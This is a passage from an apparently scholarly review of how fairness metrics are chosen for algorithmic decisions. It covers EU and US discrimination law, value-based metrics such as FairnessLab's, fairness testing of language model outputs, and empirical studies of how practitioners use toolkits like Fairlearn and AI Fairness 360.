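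The Court also considers how an employer removes a gap. In *Cresco*, where only some workers received a religious holiday, it ruled that the employer had to restore equality by extending the holiday to the others, not by taking it away. Fairness metrics don't distinguish between treating one group better and treating the other worse. In the running example, an insurer could satisfy predictive parity by making its flags in group A wrong 40% of the time, as they already are in group B.

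### Conditional demographic disparity

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) agree that EU law has no fixed test, and think this flexibility is valuable. But they worry that developers who choose the metrics and thresholds will take over decisions that belong to the courts, and that a company could pick whichever test makes its system look best. Victims are also less likely to notice discrimination by an algorithm than by a person, so courts will need statistics more than before.

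Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a standard piece of evidence called conditional demographic disparity (CDD). It starts from a protected group's share of the people a decision puts at a disadvantage and its share of the people who benefit. If a flag is a burden, group A in the running example makes up 60% of the people at a disadvantage (300 of 500) and 47% of the others (700 of 1,500). That is a demographic disparity. CDD makes the same comparison among people who share a relevant attribute R:

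D_R = protected people at a disadvantage with R / all people at a disadvantage with R

A_R = protected people who benefit with R / all people who benefit with R

There is a disparity for that attribute if D_R is greater than A_R. The measure needs no labels, so a court can use it even when nobody knows which decisions were correct.

It also improves on a cruder test that European judges have sometimes used implicitly, which counts a practice as discriminatory only if the protected group makes up a majority of those at a disadvantage and a minority of those who benefit. This works for women, who are about half the population, but gives small minorities little protection. A company with 100 white and 10 Black employees could mistreat all 10 Black employees and still pass the test by mistreating just 10 white ones as well.

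Wachter and colleagues demonstrate CDD with data on graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Across the six departments in the table below, women made up 32% of admitted applicants and 46% of rejected applicants, which looks like discrimination. The table compares men and women within each department.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's share of those admitted | Women's share of those rejected |
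|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 15% | 6% |
| B | 60% | 68% | 5% | 4% |
| C | 37% | 34% | 63% | 66% |
| D | 33% | 35% | 49% | 47% |
| E | 28% | 24% | 64% | 68% |
| F | 6% | 7% | 52% | 47% |
| All six | 44% | 30% | 32% | 46% |

Women had higher admission rates than men in four departments and slightly lower rates in two. The overall gap arose because half of the men applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7% of the women did. In an average across departments, weighted by number of applicants, women made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, so the disparity against women disappears once the comparison accounts for department.

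Whether this clears the university depends on whether it is fair to adjust for department. If women freely chose the more competitive subjects, it probably is. If schools or professors steered them away from departments A and B, adjusting for department would hide part of the problem. Hertweck and Heitz describe a similar difficulty in lending. Suppose bank clerks give men more time to repay than women. A woman with the same credit history as a man is then the safer borrower, so approving both at the same rate puts her at a disadvantage.

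Wachter and colleagues leave the courts to choose the attributes and set the threshold for an illegal disparity. They present CDD as an early warning that can't itself establish that a disparity is illegal. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) tried CDD and demographic parity on three standard datasets, including COMPAS, in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*. A method for reducing bias performed differently on each dataset, and they concluded that whether a system is legally fair depends on the case and its justification.

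The two legal papers therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Courts could start from the same statistics, as Wachter and colleagues want, even if no single metric or threshold can establish compliance, as Weerts and colleagues argue. But Weerts and colleagues add that value judgments are less explicit in metrics that let users pick which attributes justify a gap, and this applies to CDD. CDD is good evidence to bring to a judge, but a developer who calculates it alone still has to decide which reasons for a gap are legitimate.

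### American policy in 2026

American law has seemed to offer firmer guidance. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment practices that have a disparate impact, unless the employer shows business necessity. Guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) added the four-fifths rule. But Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022) found in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* that claims were harder to bring in the United States than in Europe, partly because American claimants have to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity.

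On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office objected that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of likely intent, and so pressure them to make decisions based on race. In its view, the law prohibits only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion would also let an employer defend a practice by showing that it is rational or convenient for a valid business purpose.

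Other agencies took similar steps. In July, the Education Department rescinded its own disparate impact rule (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The department would now treat a gap in who gets tutoring, like the one in the earlier example, as discrimination only if it was intentional. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026). The commission said that such cases exceed its authority and effectively force companies to take race into account (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind its hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

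These changes limit what federal agencies will pursue. They don't repeal Title VII, and an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't bind the courts. But they make the guides' legal questions much harder to answer. Two of the longer flowcharts lead to demographic parity if a law requires equal selection. An American employer that had relied on the EEOC's guidelines to answer yes to that question would now have to ask whether adjusting a model to equalize selection rates by race could itself count as discrimination. A European employer with the same model might still have to justify the gap in selection rates. The guides' legal questions can therefore be answered only for a particular place and date, and the answers can change while the model and the applicants stay the same.

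A defender of guides could reply that organizations routinely make value judgments on other people's behalf, and that somebody has to. An elected official or a hospital's board may well have authority that a data scientist lacks. That is a good reply, but it means the choice of metric depends partly on who answered the questions, and none of the four guides includes a question about who is answering.

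### Guides as records of reasons

The best defense of the guides is that they help explain a choice of metric, even though they can't prove it correct. In their paper on explaining fairness, Ruf and Detyniecki acknowledge that no choice of metric is universally optimal. They argue for publishing the path taken through a decision tree, with the reasons for each answer, because most people don't understand the statistics but are familiar with the basic questions about fairness. They built an online demonstration for the Covid-19 example.

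The record is useful even if all four premises are doubtful. In the earlier fraud example, an honest customer who had been investigated could use it to dispute the insurer's reason for choosing precision. Without it, the customer would see only that the insurer had used a metric called predictive parity, and would have little basis for an objection.

A record can also mislead. A company that already knows which metric its model passes can choose that metric and write the reasons afterwards, or pick whichever guide leads to it. The insurer could have turned a fail into a pass by switching from the Compass to the Aequitas tree and saying that it cared most about honest customers. Publishing reasons also doesn't oblige the company to respond to objections. Ruf and Detyniecki's paper presents a position and a demonstration, but doesn't test whether users understood or challenged the reasons.

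*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for civil servants from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, lists six definitions of fairness, four for groups and two for individuals. It relies on discussion rather than a decision tree to choose among them. The workbook describes the choice as a cooperative effort across the project team that draws on several disciplines, and advises teams to consult experts about whether a metric is lawful. In a workshop activity, participants practice choosing definitions that fit particular cases. The workbook also covers a document called a Fairness Position Statement.

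One of its examples is a system that helps doctors diagnose heart conditions. The training data may leave out risk factors that are more common in disadvantaged groups, so the system could work less well for them. Leslie and colleagues explain what equal true positive rates, equalized odds and counterfactual fairness would each require. Counterfactual fairness means a patient would get the same diagnosis if they belonged to a different group. Leslie and colleagues don't say which of the three the team should choose.

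This avoids making a disputed value judgment look like a technical result, and a team can raise considerations that no flowchart includes. But a confident colleague might dominate the discussion, or the team might never talk about whether the labels are reliable. A flowchart makes these problems less likely. Two teams with the same system could also choose different metrics, and an outsider would find it harder to see where they diverged than if both had followed the same flowchart.

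A team could combine the two approaches by using a tree as an agenda for its discussion, then publishing its answers, who gave them and which objections it rejected. The team should also report how the model does on the metrics it didn't choose. An insurer that chose equal false positive rates would have to publish its ratio of 1.00 for those rates and its ratio of 2.00 for false discovery rates, and explain to customers in group B why it considers the 2.00 acceptable.

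## What a fixed list of definitions leaves out

Whether or not a team follows a guide, it usually chooses a metric from definitions that somebody else wrote. *FairnessLab* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the open-source audit tool of the same name, argues that the right definition may not be among them, because no standard group fairness metric is morally appropriate in every context and in some contexts none of them is.

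People who design decision guides agree with the first claim, since otherwise nobody would need a guide. The second is a bigger problem for them, because better questions can't lead a user to the right metric if it isn't on the list.

### What the standard definitions share

The standard metrics differ in which people they compare, but they all assume a single yes-or-no decision. An insurer that can pay a claim at once, ask for receipts or send an investigator has to merge two of these options before it can fill in a confusion matrix. Setting premiums involves no yes-or-no decision, and Baumann (2025) derives separate fairness criteria for insurance pricing in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*.

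Apart from demographic parity, the metrics also assume that one label is correct. Baumann describes a widely used health care algorithm meant to find the patients with the greatest needs. It used the cost of care as a stand-in for need, so fewer Black patients got the support they needed. An auditor who counted errors against the same cost data would have repeated the mistake.

Under these definitions, all errors of the same kind count equally. A wrongful investigation adds one to the false positives whether it delays a payment by a day or by a year. The goal is also always equality between groups, even when another distribution would leave everyone better off.

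The list is a poor fit for an example in *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026), in which a treatment can save people who have a disease but causes severe side effects in people who don't. Suppose a flag in the running example means treatment, which is worth +1 to a sick person and −1 to a healthy one. Group A gains 240 − 60 = 180, or 0.18 per person. Group B gains 120 − 80 = 40, or 0.04 per person. The true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, so they don't show this difference, and no standard metric subtracts the harm from the benefit in this way.

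The whole gap comes from the base rates, because group A has more sick people to help and fewer healthy people to harm. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether the gap is unfair. But a hospital couldn't use any metric on the list to find out how much good the program did for each group.

### Building a metric from consequences

FairnessLab's users upload a table of past decisions, as they would in Aequitas, but then construct a metric instead of selecting one. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, explain the six questions that users answer:

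1. What is each outcome worth to the decision maker?
2. What is each outcome worth to the people affected? There are four values, one for each cell of the confusion matrix.
3. Which groups should the audit compare? They should be groups whose membership is a plausible cause of inequality, such as racial groups in a racist society.
4. Which people within those groups have comparable claims? A bank might decide that only applicants who would repay have a claim to a loan.
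5. Which pattern of distribution is just?
6. How much of its own goal should the decision maker give up for fairness?

The fifth question lists four patterns from political philosophy. Egalitarianism requires group averages to be as equal as possible. Maximin requires the best possible result for the worst-off group. Prioritarianism adds up the benefits to all groups but gives more weight to benefits for worse-off groups. Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach some minimum.

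The answer to question 1 produces a score for the decision maker, and the answers to questions 2 to 5 produce a fairness score. The software then tries many decision rules, each with a threshold for every group, and plots their two scores. The useful rules lie on the Pareto frontier, where neither score can improve without the other getting worse. The last question is which of those rules to choose, and the theories in the framework don't determine the answer.

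Hertweck and colleagues give an example using a German credit dataset. They set the value for the applicant at +10 for a loan that is repaid and −5 for one that ends in default. Refusal is worth −1 to someone who would have repaid, since they can try another bank, and 0 to someone who would have defaulted. They compare women and men, give a claim only to people who repay, and choose maximin. Among 40,804 combinations of thresholds, most of the rules on the frontier would lose the bank money, but a few are profitable and also score well on fairness.

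The example is flawed because its fairness score leaves out the −5 for default. Only people who repay have a claim, so a bank could get a perfect score by lending to everybody, including borrowers it would push into debt. Buijsman worried about this harm with demographic parity. The user puts a number on it at question 2, but question 4 excludes it from the score.

### Getting the standard metrics back

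Standard fairness metrics are special cases of this method. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022), by some of the same researchers, argues that these metrics differ in how they measure the benefit or harm of a decision. Wilms and Heitz list settings that reproduce the metrics. The table shows four, all with equality as the pattern.

| Metric | Value to the person | People compared |
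|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1 for a positive decision, 0 for a negative one | Everyone |
| Equal opportunity | 1 for a positive decision, 0 for a negative one | People who have the outcome |
| Predictive equality | 1 for a positive decision, 0 for a negative one | People who don't have the outcome |
| Predictive parity | 1 for having the outcome, 0 for not having it | People who receive a positive decision |

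Someone who picks demographic parity therefore treats a positive decision as equally valuable to everyone who gets it. That may be true of a free bus pass, but not of a loan or the treatment above.

### The fraud screen with costs

Suppose the insurer from the earlier fraud example decides that a wrongful investigation costs a customer 10 and a justified one costs 1. People it doesn't investigate bear no cost. In group A, 60 wrongful and 240 justified investigations cost 840 in total, an average of 0.84 per person. In group B, 80 wrongful and 120 justified ones cost 920, an average of 0.92. The insurer could also compare only some of the people:

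| People with a claim | Average cost, A | Average cost, B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Honest customers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Customers it investigates | 2.80 | 4.60 | 1.64 |

In the last two rows, equalizing average costs is the same as equalizing a standard metric. Among honest customers, the average cost is 10 times the false positive rate, so the groups' average costs are equal exactly when their false positive rates are equal. Any other positive cost would give the same result. Among investigated customers, the average cost is 1 + 9 × the false discovery rate, so equality requires equal false discovery rates. As long as the same costs apply to both groups and the goal is equality, the method yields a new criterion only when the insurer averages over all customers in each group.

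In that case the answer depends on how much worse a wrongful investigation is than a justified one. If it is k times as bad, the ratio of B's average cost to A's is

(120 + 80k) / (240 + 60k)

When k is 1, this ratio is 0.67, the same as the ratio for demographic parity. As k grows, it approaches 1.33, the ratio for the false positive share. The groups bear equal costs when k is 6. The ratio passes the Aequitas test for every value of k from 2.25 to 36.

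This is partly reassuring, since people who disagree widely about how much weight to give a wrongful investigation could still agree on the result. It also means an insurer that wanted a passing result could easily justify one.

### Equality and the worst-off group

Suppose the insurer then improves its model so that wrongful investigations fall from 60 to 30 in group A and from 80 to 76 in group B, while everything else stays the same. The average costs become 0.54 for group A and 0.88 for group B. Both groups are better off, but the gap between their average costs has grown from 0.08 to 0.34.

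Alternatively, the insurer could keep the old model and investigate eight more honest customers in group A. The average cost would then be 0.92 in both groups. This is called leveling down because it creates equality without helping anyone. The table compares both changes with the original model. The last two rows are based on the assumptions that the worse-off group counts double and that no group's average cost should exceed 0.90.

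| Pattern | Better model (0.54 and 0.88) | Eight more investigations in A (0.92 and 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Worse | Perfect |
| Worst-off group | Better | No change |
| Priority to the worse-off | Better | Worse |
| Minimum for all | Now met | Still not met |

An insurer that audited only for equality would have to reject the better model and could approve the pointless investigations. Defenders of equality can reply that a growing gap matters in itself. For example, customers in group B may reasonably feel that the insurer makes less effort for them. This is a good reason to keep looking for improvements in group B, but not to withhold improvements that are already available.

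A minimum for everyone can matter more than equality when falling below it is disastrous. In 2024, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who had helped develop FairnessLab, returned to the theory behind it in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* They repeat an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but only 40 units exist. If each person got four units, everyone would die, while unequal shares could save eight people.

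### When the best trade-off is perverse

Wilms and Heitz work out which decision rules give the best trade-offs between fairness and the decision maker's goals. Their proof covers any sensible values for the decision maker, any values for the people affected, and all four patterns. If rules may differ between groups, the best ones always set a separate threshold for each group on people's probability of having the outcome. They usually select the people above the threshold, but sometimes those below it.

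Wilms and Heitz show how this happens with the treatment that is worth +1 to the sick and −1 to the healthy. The decision maker gains 1 for each sick person treated and loses 0.5 for each healthy person treated, so without a fairness goal it would treat everyone whose chance of being sick is above 33%. Patients benefit on average only if their chance is above 50%. Their example then requires equal average benefit in two invented groups.

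One of the best trade-offs is to treat people in the first group only above a threshold of 42% and to treat everyone in the second group. The higher threshold spares some people in the first group a treatment that would probably harm them. Treating everyone in the second group exposes some of them to that probable harm, which narrows the gap by making the better-off group worse off. To narrow the gap further, the best rule is to stop treating the people in the second group who are most likely to be sick.

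No hospital should do this, and a user who chose maximin would have no reason to, because neither step in the second group helps the first group. Measuring consequences instead of using standard metrics therefore doesn't prevent absurd results if the user still aims for equality. Baumann also finds cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

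Employers and lenders who face legal pressure to look for less discriminatory alternatives can judge any model against the limit that the proof establishes. But on the Adult census data, Wilms and Heitz ran an existing algorithm that had no access to the sensitive attribute and had to keep the gap in selection rates to 5 percentage points. It still ended up with roughly the group-specific thresholds that the theory predicts, so a rule against using the attribute wouldn't have prevented them. The theory also handles only one fairness score at a time, so it can't yet cover equalized odds, which has two conditions.

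### The people behind the averages

FairnessLab's scores are group averages, so they don't show differences within a group. Group B's average cost is 0.92, but 800 of its members bear no cost, 120 bear a cost of 1, and 80 bear a cost of 10. Theories of justice mostly concern individuals, and Hertweck, Heitz and Loi now separate two questions that the earlier framework combined: how close a system comes to a just distribution among individuals, and whether its failures burden some groups more than others. They think group fairness metrics can test only the second.

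A system can do well on group fairness and badly on individual fairness. If a bank clerk decides every loan by tossing a coin, group averages will be about equal, but equally deserving applicants will get different results. In another of their examples, six people earn between €10 and €60 an hour. Whether the three lowest wages all go to one group or the wages alternate between the two groups, the worst-off person earns €10, so maximin applied to individuals rates both cases the same. But the group averages are €20 and €50 in the first case, and €30 and €40 in the second.

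For maximin, they suggest comparing the worst-off 5% of each group. In the fraud example, that means 50 people per group, all of whom bear a cost of 10, so the groups are equal on this measure. They also suggest checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off. The chance of bearing the highest cost is 6% in group A and 8% in group B, so the groups are unequal on this second measure. Even people who agree on the pattern would still have to choose a metric.

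### Harms outside the model's outputs

All of these methods, including FairnessLab's, take the system as given and calculate something from its decisions. Hertweck and colleagues used FairnessLab to audit COMPAS and found decision rules that improved on the existing ones in both bias and efficiency. Yet they write that separate thresholds for each group can't make a tool like COMPAS fair. In their view, auditing a risk score can't repair the racism built into the American justice system, and using the score to decide whom to detain may get in the way of deeper reform. They also question whether COMPAS's predictions are accurate enough to use at all.

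Some systems shouldn't exist, however well they score on fairness metrics. Australia's "robodebt" system, another of Baumann's cases, miscalculated social security overpayments and pursued vulnerable people for the money. If it had made these mistakes equally often in every group, it would have satisfied predictive equality and still demanded money people didn't owe.

Output statistics also don't show how a model reaches its decisions. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model can favor a group on one feature and penalize it on another, so that the two biases cancel out and selection rates match. Ferrara's test first estimates how much each feature contributed to each person's result. A second model then predicts people's group from these contributions alone, and the first model fails if the predictions are better than chance.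 The test is strict, because if one group works fewer hours and the model uses hours worked, the contributions will differ even when the same rule applies to everybody.

A single audit also misses effects over time. Suppose two neighborhoods have 1,000 homes each, and 20% of the homes in both have violations. A city inspects 300 homes at random in the first and 100 in the second, and finds 60 and 20 violations. If it divides next year's 400 inspections in proportion to the violations it found, it will again inspect 300 homes in the first neighborhood and 100 in the second. This pattern can continue indefinitely, and the program will satisfy predictive parity every year because 20% of inspections in both neighborhoods find violations. Checking demographic parity would reveal the imbalance but not its cause. Baumann classifies feedback loops like this one, in which a system's decisions shape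 the data and people it deals with later.

Other harms don't involve a decision about any particular person. Ferrara gives the example of a navigation service that improves traffic overall but steers pedestrians away from a neighborhood's shops. The shopkeepers lose business but don't appear in the data as applicants or suspects. Researchers could measure these losses, but only by tracking what happens in the neighborhood, which an audit table with one row per decision doesn't record.

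### Text from language models

The list fits worst when a system produces free text. A summary of a patient's notes is not a positive or negative prediction, there is no single correct version to serve as a label, and the patient's group may not be recorded. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that large language models (LLMs) serve so many populations and purposes that conventional group metrics become intractable for the model as a whole.

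Turning the output into multiple-choice answers doesn't always make fairness metrics useful. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) asked six models questions such as who stole some merchandise, about people who differed in race and in either gender or economic status. When the text didn't say who did it, the models mostly gave the correct answer, "unknown", which left too few other answers for the fairness metrics to be informative. When the text did identify the person, accuracy depended on whether the right answer matched a stereotype. Models did better on answers that fit stereotypes about race and economic status, but five of the six did better on answers that contradicted stereotypes about race and gender.

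Users of LangFair, a Python package from developers at the American health care company CVS Health, test a model on prompts from their own application. In *LangFair*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) say that toolkits such as Aequitas and Fairlearn aren't tailored to generated text. Bouchard (2024) describes the package's selection framework in *Bring Your Own Prompts*. The choice of metric depends on the task, whether the prompts mention a protected attribute such as sex, and what stakeholders care about most.

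| Task | What LangFair measures |
|---|---|
| Generating text | Toxic language and stereotypes; if prompts mention a protected attribute and answers shouldn't depend on it, also how much answers change when it changes |
| Classifying people | Selection rates, or the error rates from the Aequitas tree's assistive or punitive branch |
| Recommending items | How much lists of recommendations change when the protected attribute changes, under the same two conditions |

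The software replaces words such as "he" with "she" in a prompt and compares the two responses for sentiment and similarity. A difference isn't always unfair, because good medical advice can depend on a patient's sex. Users must therefore first decide whether the answers should match.

Testing the actual application is an improvement. Bouchard tried five models on five sets of prompts and found that results varied far more between sets of prompts than between models. A company that relied on a model's benchmark score could therefore badly misjudge the risk in its own product.

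But the framework still ends in a fixed list, with some of the old problems. For a punitive classification, it recommends both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate without ranking them, though they lead to opposite conclusions in the running example. The question about protected attributes also depends on explicit words. A prompt written in African American English may reveal the writer's race without mentioning it, so a user might answer "no" and skip the test for changed answers. The toxicity and stereotype scores come partly from other trained classifiers, whose mistakes carry over into the audit.

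### In defense of a short list

A regulator could accept every criticism of the standard metrics and still prefer them. An outsider can calculate a false positive rate from two counts, without asking the insurer how bad an investigation is. The rate means the same thing at every insurer and in every year, so a regulator can compare results and notice when a company changes its method. A company that designs its own metric can adjust the values, the people with a claim, the pattern and the minimum until its model passes.

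The fraud example supports this worry. The insurer can make average harm exactly equal across groups by rating a wrongful investigation six times as bad as a justified one, and nobody could prove that the right number is 10. FairnessLab's developers don't have a reliable way to settle such questions. Hertweck and colleagues say they only sketch how to get these values from stakeholders, and that experts' judgments may not match the preferences of the people affected.

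The FairnessLab paper answers that users who adopt a standard metric still make these choices implicitly, and that such metrics are tempting because they let users avoid making them explicitly. Demographic parity gives wrongful and justified investigations equal weight, while the false positive share gives justified ones none. Neither weighting is more objective than a ratio of 10 to 1. The paper also argues, much as Ruf and Detyniecki do, for publishing every choice with its justification, which might make it harder for companies to pass off an inappropriate metric as proof of fairness.

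A short list doesn't prevent tailoring either. As the fraud screen example showed, an insurer that can choose freely among the standard metrics can already find one it passes. Having somebody else choose the metric before the company sees its results does prevent tailoring. A regulator could do that with a standard metric or a custom one, though a standard metric is easier because there is less to specify.

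A few standard metrics, reported by every company in the same form, are better for comparison and enforcement. Values and patterns are worth the extra work when deciding whether to adopt a particular model, especially if a positive decision helps some people and harms others. Instead of defending a single number, an insurer could report that group B bears the larger burden if a wrongful investigation is more than six times as bad as a justified one, and that group A does if it is less than six times as bad. It could then let customers who have been investigated say which is closer to the truth.

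## How practitioners choose metrics when they use toolkits

The person who picks a fairness metric from a list of definitions is often a data scientist with a deadline. Whether they choose sensibly depends on the standard used to judge the choice. Suppose a data scientist audits a tutoring model and chooses equal true positive rates. The most demanding standard is that students end up better off than they would have under another metric. An easier one is that the data scientist can say whom the metric compares and why those students matter most. Two other standards are that a colleague with the same facts and priorities would have chosen the same metric, and that the data scientist chose it before knowing that the model would pass.

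A choice can meet one of these standards and fail the rest. For example, someone who copies a metric from a tutorial may happen to copy a good one. Researchers have mostly studied people's reasoning, which they can observe in an hour, whereas measuring the effect on students could take years.

The early studies didn't have practitioners use a toolkit on a task. In 2021, Lee and Singh compared six open-source toolkits and used interviews and a survey to find out where the toolkits fell short of practitioners' needs. That same year, Richardson and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners about a simulated scenario and showed them results that the researchers had already produced with toolkits. The study led to a rubric for evaluating toolkits, but it couldn't show what practitioners would do if they had to produce the results themselves. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede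 and colleagues (2021) noted that organizational factors were one reason people used fairness tools differently than the designers intended.

### Eleven people and a tutoring model

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched practitioners work with Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. They recruited people who had dealt with fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Of the 41 who responded, 11 finished the study.

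Participants received data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools. Before the interview, they spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to predict students' performance, so that teachers could decide who should get tutoring. In the interview, they explored the two toolkits for about half an hour, then picked one and wrote code to measure and reduce unfairness, thinking aloud as they went.

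Most of the practitioners copied code from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to work out what the choice of metrics or sensitive attributes might imply. Anyone who copies an example also adopts its metric, which someone else chose for a different problem.

The earlier tutoring program with 50 places shows how relying on the metrics in a toolkit's examples could go wrong. Fairlearn's worked examples use demographic parity and equalized odds. The school offers places to 3.8% of group A and 1.2% of group B, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. The equalized odds difference is 4 points, because recall is 8% in group A and 4% in group B. A student who needs tutoring is therefore twice as likely to get it in group A as in group B, even though both differences look small. Deng and colleagues studied how participants chose metrics but don't report which ones they ended up with, so the study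 doesn't show how good those choices were.

The toolkits also influenced how participants set up the problem. Seven started with regression, which predicts a number such as a grade. Five of the seven switched to classification, here predicting whether a student falls below some cutoff, after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. One of them adopted the type of model in Fairlearn's example notebook because that made the notebook easier to follow. Only two participants objected to letting the software shape the problem.

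The switch can be reasonable, since a school deciding whether to offer a student tutoring needs a cutoff. But the cutoff determines the base rates. Suppose 40% of group A and 20% of group B would score below 10 out of 20, while 10% of each group would score below 7. The base rates differ with a cutoff of 10, so the families of metrics conflict, but a cutoff of 7 makes the base rates equal and removes the conflict. A change made for a code example can therefore determine whether there is a hard choice of metric.

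Seven participants tried to make their models fair by removing or ignoring attributes such as sex or address, but none considered whether the remaining features could act as proxies for those attributes. A toolkit could have shown them whether a gap between groups remained, but only if they had kept the attribute for the audit.

The study may make practitioners look more careless than they are. Its participants were seeing both toolkits for the first time and had little time to use them. Several wanted to consult experts before going further, including one who would "definitely chat with education experts and legal experts even before the modeling", but they were working alone.

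However, participants said that in their everyday work they would also look for a quick example, and a survey by the same researchers supports this. Of the 24 people who answered a question about how they would approach a fairness problem, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution. Only five of 31 said their organization had a defined process for fairness. The survey is weak evidence about the profession as a whole, because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and online communities, and only 21 of the 56 respondents finished it.

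The survey also suggests that many people may first learn about fairness from the example code they copy, since 32 of 39 respondents said they would probably explore a toolkit to learn about fairness concepts. That code may be out of date. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) found that only 20 of 62 open-source fairness projects were actively maintained.

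### Thirty practitioners and hospital data

Critics of toolkits need to show that people would do better without them. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, came closer to testing this by comparing practitioners before and after they learned to use one. Of the 30 people they recruited between April and June 2022, 10 had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness, 11 had used Fairlearn and 9 had used AI Fairness 360.

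All 30 participants worked on a model to predict which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. The experienced practitioners could use their usual toolkit. The novices did the task without a toolkit, took a tutorial on one of the two toolkits, and then did a second task, predicting which patients would use medical services heavily.

Thinking about fairness didn't come naturally to the novices in the first task. In the second, after the tutorial, they discussed whether their models' predictions might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and thought about how to fix problems. One said that seeing the toolkit work had made them realize that bias could come from more than the dataset. The experienced practitioners mostly used toolkits to work faster and to explain fairness to colleagues who couldn't code.

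But many participants used the toolkits uncritically. They applied every available metric without considering what each one meant or whether it suited the case, or declared a model satisfactory once a metric, often chosen arbitrarily, reached a certain value.

| Experience with fairness | Took the toolkit at face value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Some | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| Much | 2 of 11 | 18% |

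The pattern is plausible, but the groups are small. If experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the top and bottom rows would occur about 8% of the time. The experienced practitioners may also have been unusually interested in the subject, since some recruiting took place in the toolkits' own online communities.

How people had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. Seven participants had spent time with fairness researchers and three had worked in interdisciplinary teams, and all ten judged metrics by how well they fit the use case. Half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without thinking about what they meant. Four participants had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits but mentioned no harms in the interview.

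Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference in how users of Fairlearn and users of AI Fairness 360 thought about harm. They also did not find that toolkits made people more or less likely to consider questions of harm beyond unfair predictions, such as whether the hospital should use a model at all. Practitioners disagreed about how toolkits affected their thinking. One said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox", while another thought that the long list of options taught people how difficult the subject is.

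The comparison can't isolate the effect of the software. Every novice did the two tasks in the same order with a tutorial in between, and the interviewers asked questions throughout. Asked whether the toolkit had changed their perspective, one participant said the discussion had done more. Others began to think about which metric to choose only after the interviewers asked about a specific use and what different choices would mean.

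This is encouraging for decision guides, which also use questions. But a flowchart can't follow up on a vague answer as an interviewer can.

### The metrics on the screen

The metrics that a tool displays can affect a decision even if the user never chooses among them. Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, asked 24 machine learning practitioners to choose one of three models for catching toxic comments on a social media platform. The participants saw three pages of results and chose a model to deploy after each one:

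- overall accuracy, including separate figures for toxic and harmless comments
- the same figures for comments that mentioned particular groups, such as Black, gay or deaf people
- sentences in which one identity word replaced another, with the effect on each model's classification

Ashktorab and colleagues found that the type of metric people saw affected which models they considered fair. The study tested group fairness on its second page and individual fairness on its third, so participants' later choices could also reflect what they had already seen. Still, the result suggests that whoever designs a toolkit's opening screen has some control over which model a company deploys.

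### Current practice

The two studies of Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 are several years old. Since then, both toolkits have changed and AI coding assistants have become common. Even *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, published in 2025, is based on interviews from 2022 with 11 practitioners who built recommender systems at seven big technology companies.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest view, reviewing 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a public incident or acting on their own initiative. In studies published after 2023, many described established company procedures. Some teams now consider unfairness when they first define the problem, and some developers test for it out of habit.

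Interviews by Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, give a much less favorable picture. They spoke to 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries, with between six months and 18 years of experience, and asked how they checked whether a model was fair. The paper gives two different sets of counts:

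| How participants checked fairness | Main results | Summary of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Group or individual fairness metrics | 3 | 2 |
| Ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy | 11 | 16 |
| No metrics, or only informal checks | 12 | 8 |

The discrepancy may come from participants who fit more than one category. The paper lists one under both fairness metrics and performance measures, and another under both performance measures and no metrics. The main finding holds either way, because 23 or 24 of the 26 participants didn't use an explicit fairness metric.

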